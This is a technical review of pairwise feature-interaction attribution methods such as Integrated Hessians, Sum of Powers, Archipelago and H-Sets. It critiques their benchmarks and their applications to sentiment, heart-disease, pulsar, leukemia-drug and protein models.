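The *H-Sets* experiments covered four image classifiers on ImageNet and CUB, with 1,000 correctly classified images. They did not include IH. The main measure, ROAD, removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, fills the gaps from neighboring pixels with some noise, and records how far the model's performance drops. A larger drop means the explanation found pixels the model relied on.

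The table gives the ImageNet results. MoXI builds a group by repeatedly adding the image patch that most increases the model's confidence. DeepLIFT is a first-order method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

| Network | IG | Archipelago | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
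| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

H-Sets beat Archipelago on all four networks. DeepLIFT, which ignores interactions, did better than H-Sets on two of them, a result that appears only in the appendix. On CUB, H-Sets scored highest on every network, between 0.60 and 0.65, while Archipelago scored between 0.06 and 0.55. H-Sets' explanations were also the sparsest, or tied for the sparsest, in five of the eight combinations of network and data set.

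The results don't establish how much the Hessian contributed. Choosing the starting pixels at random instead of by IG lowered the ImageNet scores from 0.26–0.38 to 0.17–0.32, so first-order attributions account for a good part of the performance. Varying the Hessian threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 kept the MobileNetV3 score between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. *H-Sets* interprets this as robustness, but we would also expect it if the exact interactions mattered little. A more direct test would keep the same starting pixels and fill each group with neighboring pixels or those with the next-highest IG values.

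H-Sets is also slow. It took 16 to 46 seconds to explain each ImageNet image, compared with 8 to 14 seconds for Archipelago and less than 0.3 seconds for IG.

### The case for a complete list

Defenders of IH and SP can reply that a group score is a total, and that their tables show the terms that add up to it. In the "bad" and "awful" example, Archipelago gives the pair a score of −1.5. SP gives −1 for each word and +0.5 for the pair term, which sum to −1.5 and also show that the words overlap. The positive pair term misleads only readers who see it without the two main effects.

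This reply also applies to groups of more than two features. If Archipelago's groups are correct, so that no interaction crosses between them, then under any linear, complete method that assigns zero to null features, the entries within each group add up to the group's score. A user can therefore calculate the group scores from an IH or SP table, but not the table from the group scores.

Tsang and colleagues allow for this kind of summing with IG, but not with IH. They propose an axiom called Set Attribution, which requires that if a model is a sum of functions of separate groups, each group receives the value of its own function. Tsang and colleagues note that IG can satisfy the axiom if the user adds up its values within each group. They reject IH with the example ReLU(x1 + x3 + 1) + ReLU(x2) + 1, and state that IH always gives feature 2 zero. In fact, only its pair terms are zero. Feature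 2 interacts with nothing, so its main effect in IH equals its IG value. (The example also breaks the axiom's own condition that each group's function must be zero somewhere, because ReLU(x2) + 1 is always at least 1.)

A complete table is also more reliable when detection fails. For min(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, 2), Archipelago reports four separate effects of 1 and no interaction. SP and Shapley–Taylor give the same four main effects, plus −1/3 for each of the six pairs. Each method's terms sum to the correct total of 2, and the negative pair terms reflect the saturation.

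The group score has advantages for larger groups. A table of main effects and pairs for a 20-word sentence has 210 entries, while Archipelago might show a dozen groups. For x1x2x3, the group score assigns 1 to the whole group, whereas SP has to split that 1 among three pairs.

For a group of two features, ArchDetect's all-off context already uses the model's outputs with neither feature on, with each on alone, and with both on. From these four outputs, Archipelago could display the two separate effects, the signed interaction and the group score together without running the model again.

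## What the experiments show

To check whether a method finds a network's interactions, researchers must already know what those interactions are. Janizek and colleagues therefore ran their main accuracy tests on simulated data, using formulas they had written and networks that reproduced them almost exactly. They then applied IH to models of film reviews, heart disease, pulsars and leukemia drugs, for which no such formula exists.

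### Removing interactions and retraining

The main test adapts remove-and-retrain, a benchmark that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019 for single-feature attributions. In the original version, researchers erase the features a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much its performance drops. A faster drop indicates a better ranking.

Erasing both features of a pair would not isolate their interaction, because it would also remove what each feature does alone. Janizek and colleagues give the example x1 + x2 + 0.1x3x4, with every feature equal to 1. The only interaction is between features 3 and 4, but erasing features 1 and 2 removes 2 of the 2.1 units of output. They removed interactions from the labels instead:

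1. Draw ten features independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Choose 20 of the 45 possible pairs at random. The label is the sum of αg(xi, xj) over these pairs, where g is the same function for every pair and the random coefficients α sum to 1.
3. Train a network with three layers of 64 ReLU units. It explained more than 99% of the variance in the labels.
4. Use an interaction method to rank the pairs in each sample.
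5. Remove the top pair by multiplying its term in the label by a random number from a standard normal distribution. Retrain the network five times and record its average error on held-out data.
6. Repeat step 5 for the next pair in the ranking.

Removing a pair that is not among the 20 changes nothing, so a method loses ground whenever it ranks such a pair highly.

The team ran the test with five choices of g: xixj, tanh(xi + xj), cos(xi + xj), max(xi, xj) and min(xi, xj). For all five, the error rose faster with IH than with the Hessian at the input, ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection or Contextual Decomposition, which splits the signal in each layer into a part due to chosen features and a part due to the rest. IH performed about as well as sampled versions of the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor.

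In the text of the 2020 preprint, Janizek and colleagues claim that IH beat every existing method on every function, but a figure caption makes an exception for the sampled Shapley interaction index. The journal version includes the same exception.

Some competing methods had disadvantages unrelated to their ability to detect interactions. For a term αxixj, the Hessian at the input is α in every sample, even when xi is close to zero and the term contributes almost nothing. It therefore ranks pairs by their coefficients, while the test requires ranking them by the terms' values in each sample. Multiplying the Hessian by ΔiΔj would fix this. With a zero baseline and a perfectly trained network, the result would be twice IH's pair term, so the ranking would be the same.

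ArchDetect has the same problem if it divides by the sizes of the changes, as in the formula Janizek and colleagues published. Neural Interaction Detection produces one ranking for the whole data set, so the team had to remove the same pairs from every sample. IH's lead on products may therefore come more from its factor ΔiΔj than from averaging along a path. Averaging probably also helps in a real ReLU network, where the Hessian at a single point gives little information.

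### What the test counts as an interaction

Multiplying a term by random noise removes the whole term, including any individual effects of xi and xj. This adds noise to a sample's label with a variance equal to the square of αg(xi, xj). The ideal ranking for this test therefore uses the absolute value of the whole term, not the size of the interaction within it.

For products, the two are the same. For the other functions, they can be very different. The table shows how much of each term's variance a sum of single-feature functions can reproduce when the features are independent and normally distributed, as they are here:

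| Term | Additive share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| xixj | 0% | 100% |
| cos(xi + xj) | 39% | 61% |
| max(xi, xj) or min(xi, xj) | 85% | 15% |
| tanh(xi + xj) | 91% | 9% |

The main figure in the paper shows the results for tanh, where most of what the test removes is additive. Two pairs with equal coefficients show how this could penalize an accurate method. With a zero baseline, their scores are:

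| Values of the two features | tanh of their sum | SP pair term | IH pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.54 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 1.5 and −1 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The ideal ranking for the test puts the first pair ahead, although the second has a much stronger interaction under either method. IH's good result on tanh is still informative, because a large coefficient increases both the whole term and its interaction. The published plots do not include a ranking by the true terms, so they don't show how close any method came to the best possible result.

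A stricter test could add noise only to what remains of each term after subtracting its single-feature effects, but the experimenter would first have to define those effects. With a zero baseline, the effect of xi in tanh(xi + xj) is tanh(xi). Functional ANOVA averages tanh(xi + xj) over the values of xj, which gives a flatter curve. Using either definition makes the ground truth depend on one choice of decomposition. Products of independent features with zero means avoid this problem, since both definitions assign the whole term to the pair.

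The test also does not measure sign or scale. The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so replacing αg with −αg would not change the results. A method that ranks pairs by magnitude could get every sign wrong, or report every interaction at a tenth of its size, and still score perfectly.

### Rank correlations and randomized networks

The preprint describes a second accuracy test, which the main text of the journal version omits. Janizek and colleagues simulated two data sets with five independent, normally distributed features. The label was the sum of all pairwise products in one data set and a sum of pairwise minimum and maximum functions in the other. They found that IH's scores consistently had a higher rank correlation with the true interactions than the other methods' scores did.

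Comparing the scores with the true interactions by rank correlation is more direct than remove-and-retrain, because it doesn't depend on retraining a network on noisy labels. But rank correlation measures only order, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change it. For the minimum and maximum functions, the comparison also requires a definition of the true interaction.

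Both versions of the paper also report two checks based on a 2018 proposal by Adebayo and colleagues. Janizek and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of tanh units to predict the sum of all ten pairwise products of five features, with coefficients whose magnitudes ranged from 1 to 10. They compared this network's IH scores with those of a network with random weights and those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases.

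A method that highlighted the same pairs regardless of what the network had learned would fail these checks. IH passes them, which shows that its scores depend on the trained model, but the scores could still be wrong. For example, reversing the sign of every score would leave a correlation of 0 unchanged.

### Whether these tests can separate the Integrated Hessian from Sum of Powers

None of these tests included SP, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published later. For products with a zero baseline, including it would not have changed the rankings, because IH gives the pair half of αxixj and SP gives it all of αxixj.

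For the other functions, the Shapley results are a good guide to how SP would have performed, because the simulated labels contain no interactions among three or more features. If a network reproduced those labels exactly, SP, Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index would all give each pair its synergy, provided they used the same baseline. Since IH performed about as well as the sampled Shapley scores, the test would probably not have distinguished IH from SP either.

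IH and SP should differ sharply on the maximum and minimum functions. For max(xi, xj) with a zero baseline, the line from the baseline to almost any input meets the kink at xi = xj only at the baseline, where IH's weight is zero. IH's pair term is then zero, while the synergy at (2, 1) is −1. IH still ranked these interactions well in the trained network. Its success must have come from the choice of baseline, the smoothing, or the way the network approximated the kink, rather than from the formula for the maximum itself.

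A remove-and-retrain test could distinguish the two methods if its label mixed different kinds of terms. Suppose one pair contributes x1x2 and another contributes 1.2x3³x4, with every feature equal to 1. SP gives the pairs 1 and 1.2. IH gives them 0.5 and 0.45, because it assigns a smaller share of a monomial to the pair when the exponents are unequal. Removing the second pair first, as SP would, adds more noise to the label, so SP would do better. The published test could not reveal this difference because it used one function for all 20 pairs in each data set, and all five functions treat their two features symmetrically.

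To compare signs, an experimenter could train a network on x1x2 − 2x1⁹x2 and explain its output at (1, 1), where IH should give the pair a small positive score and SP a score of −1. This test can confirm that the methods disagree on a real network, but it can't determine which is right unless the experimenter already accepts a definition of the interaction, such as the synergy. Baniecki and colleagues also rely on a view of what the right answer should be when they object to the main effect that IH assigned to a minus sign in their arithmetic transformer.

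### Film reviews

For text, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model, to classify film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. It reached 90.7% accuracy on the validation set, compared with 82% for a convolutional network trained from scratch. The attribution baseline was the embedding of the padding token, and they summed the scores over the coordinates of each word's embedding to get one score per pair of words.

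In one example, DistilBERT classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. IH gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction in DistilBERT, but found mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as between "movie" and "bad". The team concluded that DistilBERT had learned negation and the simpler network had not.

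The two predictions support that conclusion even without the interaction scores. A positive score alone doesn't show a reversal, because IH also gives positive interactions to pairs such as "bad" and "awful", whose effects merely overlap. Telling the two apart requires comparing the pair term with the words' separate effects, but the team left these main effects out of the plots to make the interactions easier to see.

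The separate effects also depend on the method. Suppose that "not" alone lowers the output by 0.2, "bad" alone lowers it by 1, and the two together raise it by 0.8. The model is then −0.2x1 − x2 + 2x1x2:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | −0.2 | −1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| IH | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both methods give the pair a positive score, but IH also makes "not" look like a positive word.

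The color scale in the convolutional network's plot runs from −0.0015 to 0.0015, compared with −0.4 to 0.4 for DistilBERT. These small scores are not good evidence that the network combines words only weakly, because IH could miss interactions that arise in its max pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each group of neighboring units. Like ReLU, it has kinks and no curvature elsewhere, and smoothing the ReLUs does not smooth it.

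In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", "painfully" has a negative IG attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny". Janizek and colleagues interpret this as evidence that DistilBERT understands the phrase. That may be right, but a model with no knowledge of phrases can also produce a positive interaction if its output is a probability. Suppose "funny" adds 2 to the log-odds and "painfully" subtracts 1, with a baseline probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.88 with "funny" alone, 0.27 with "painfully" alone and 0.73 with both. The synergy is 0.73 − 0.88 − 0.27 + 0.50 = +0.08, and IH gives the pair +0.05, even though the two words' effects on the log-odds are additive. If the interaction remained when the analysis was repeated on the log-odds scale, that would rule out this explanation.

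In another example, a review praises a director's work with a mainly nonprofessional cast. IG gives the word "nonprofessional" a positive attribution, which IH divides into a negative main effect and a larger positive contribution from interactions with the surrounding words. The negative main effect suggests that the word is negative by itself, but a main effect in IH can include part of the word's interactions. Running the model once more with only "nonprofessional" present would show whether the word is negative by itself.

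IH gave some word pairs scores the team did not expect, such as a negative interaction for "a good" and a positive one for "this english". Janizek and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little training data, or may have learned effects among more than two words. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the examples weak evidence for IH, because no score can count against the method if intuitive scores count as successes and unintuitive ones count as discoveries about the model.

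### Heart disease and pulsars

The heart disease model used 13 features from 298 patients and classified 87% of the 60 test patients correctly. Janizek and colleagues computed its interactions with Expected Hessians, using the training patients as baselines. As expected, the model predicted a higher risk for patients with calcium deposits in more of their major coronary arteries. The interaction between these deposits and being female was negative. The team connected this to evidence that doctors often fail to recognize heart disease in women.

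This conclusion relies on the sign of the score, which averaging over baselines makes harder to interpret. If the model contains a product of the two features, Expected Hessians measures each feature from its average value. Leaving aside any correlation between the features, a negative coefficient then gives negative scores to women with more deposits than average and men with fewer, and positive scores to women with fewer and men with more. The pattern across patients, which the team examined, is therefore more informative than the sign for any one patient.

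Even a correct interaction score would describe only the model. The same network predicted a higher risk for patients without chest pain than for those with chest pain typical of heart disease. The team suggested that bias or encoding problems in the data might explain this. The data set included only 96 women, so the interaction with sex could have a similar cause.

The pulsar example is a better check. A pulsar is a rotating star that emits regular radio pulses, and the model had to distinguish 1,639 pulsars from 16,259 cases of radio interference. One feature, the kurtosis of the pulse profile, separates most of the two classes by itself. When the kurtosis is between about 0 and 2, a second feature helps, because signals whose strength varies more as astronomers correct for dispersion are more likely to be pulsars. A plot of the training data shows this pattern, and the interaction scores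 were highest in the same range. The check supports the location and sign of the interaction, but it was only visual, and the team did not compare IH with any other method.

### Leukemia drugs

The leukemia example is the only application Janizek and colleagues checked with a statistical test. Each of its 12,362 samples records how one patient's cancer cells responded to a pair of drugs. The 1,235 features are 46 indicators for the drugs, 112 for the molecules they target, and 1,077 gene-pathway values, which the network computes from the activity of 15,377 genes.

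IG ranked the drug Venetoclax as the most important feature, but its attribution varied widely between samples. IH gave Venetoclax a negative interaction with another drug, Artemisinin. The team described this interaction as strong and attributed some of the variation to it. The plotted scales suggest that it accounted for only a small share, since the axis for Venetoclax's attributions runs from −0.05 to 0.15 and the axis for the interaction runs from −0.0025 to 0.0005.

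To check the interaction, the team used measurements of each drug alone, which the model had never seen. They calculated the combination index, a standard measure of how two drugs work together:

combination index = a/A + b/B

Here A and B are the doses at which each drug alone kills half of the cells, and a and b are the doses that kill half when the drugs are used together. If each drug alone requires 10 units and the combination requires 5 units of each, the index is 1 and there is no interaction. If the combination requires 3 units of each, the index is 0.6, which indicates synergy. If it requires 8 units of each, the index is 1.6, which indicates that the drugs work against each other.

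The team split the samples treated with both drugs into those with an index below 1 and those with an index above 1. IH scores were higher in the synergistic group (p = 2.31 × 10⁻⁴). This is good evidence that the scores carry information about real drug interactions, especially since the model was trained without single-drug data.

However, the test compares the two groups with each other, not with zero. Adding the same amount to every score could turn them all positive without changing the p-value. The result therefore supports the claim that more negative scores go with less synergy, but not that the interaction is negative. The team also does not report the size of the difference or the number of samples in each group.

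The sign of the scores is also hard to interpret. The team takes a negative score to mean that the response is weaker than the drugs' separate effects would suggest, which is correct only if the model's output rises with response. But their appendix describes the output as the dose needed to kill half of the cells, which falls as the response improves. On that scale, a negative score would mean that the drugs work at a lower dose together. The team's interpretation is consistent with their other results, including the positive attributions for Venetoclax, so they may have converted the output without mentioning it.

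The encoding of the drugs also affects the score. When Venetoclax is present, its own indicator and the indicators for its target molecules all switch on. The reported interaction is only between the two drugs' own indicators, so it leaves out anything the network computes from their targets. Adding up the scores for all of each drug's indicators would measure their interaction more completely.

Checking the sign by switching the drugs on one at a time is harder here than for text, because the synergy uses the model's predictions for a single drug and every training sample contains exactly two. IH avoids single-drug inputs, but it evaluates the model with both drugs partly present, which is equally unlike the training data.

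The team also found that the interaction tended to be more negative in samples with higher activity in a pathway of cancer genes. The choice of method affects this trend less than it affects the interaction's sign. Suppose the two drugs contribute c + dx3 when both are present and nothing otherwise, where x3 is the pathway's activity. With a zero baseline, SP gives the drug pair c + dx3/3 and IH gives it c/2 + 2dx3/9. These two values can have opposite signs if c and d have opposite signs, but both values fall as x3 rises if d is negative.

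### The protein experiment

The main text of the synergy paper contains no experiments. A 2023 workshop version by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adds Ali Ghafelebashi as an author. According to its abstract, tests on protein data show "favorable performance against the state-of-the-art approach" for the proposed method. The workshop was part of the conference that published the full paper, but the full paper's abstract in the proceedings does not mention these tests.

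The claim is too general to show how IH and SP compare on a trained network. The workshop abstract introduces several gradient-based methods but doesn't specify which one the experiment tested. It also doesn't name the model, the competing approach or the performance measure, and it makes no claim about the sign or size of any interaction.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Physicochemical Properties of Protein Tertiary Structure* (2013), the public data set contains 45,730 decoys (candidate protein structures) from five rounds of CASP, a competition in predicting protein structure. The task is to predict how far each candidate is from the true structure, on a scale from 0 to 21 ångströms.

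Nobody knows the correct interactions in a model of these data, so an experiment would have to measure performance indirectly. The features also cause a problem for methods that switch them on and off separately. One feature is a protein's total surface area, and another is its exposed non-polar area, which is part of that total. With a zero baseline, calculating this pair's synergy requires the model's output for a protein that has a non-polar area but no surface. SP uses the same output because it gives each pair its full synergy. IH reduces both areas in proportion, so the non-polar area never exceeds the total.
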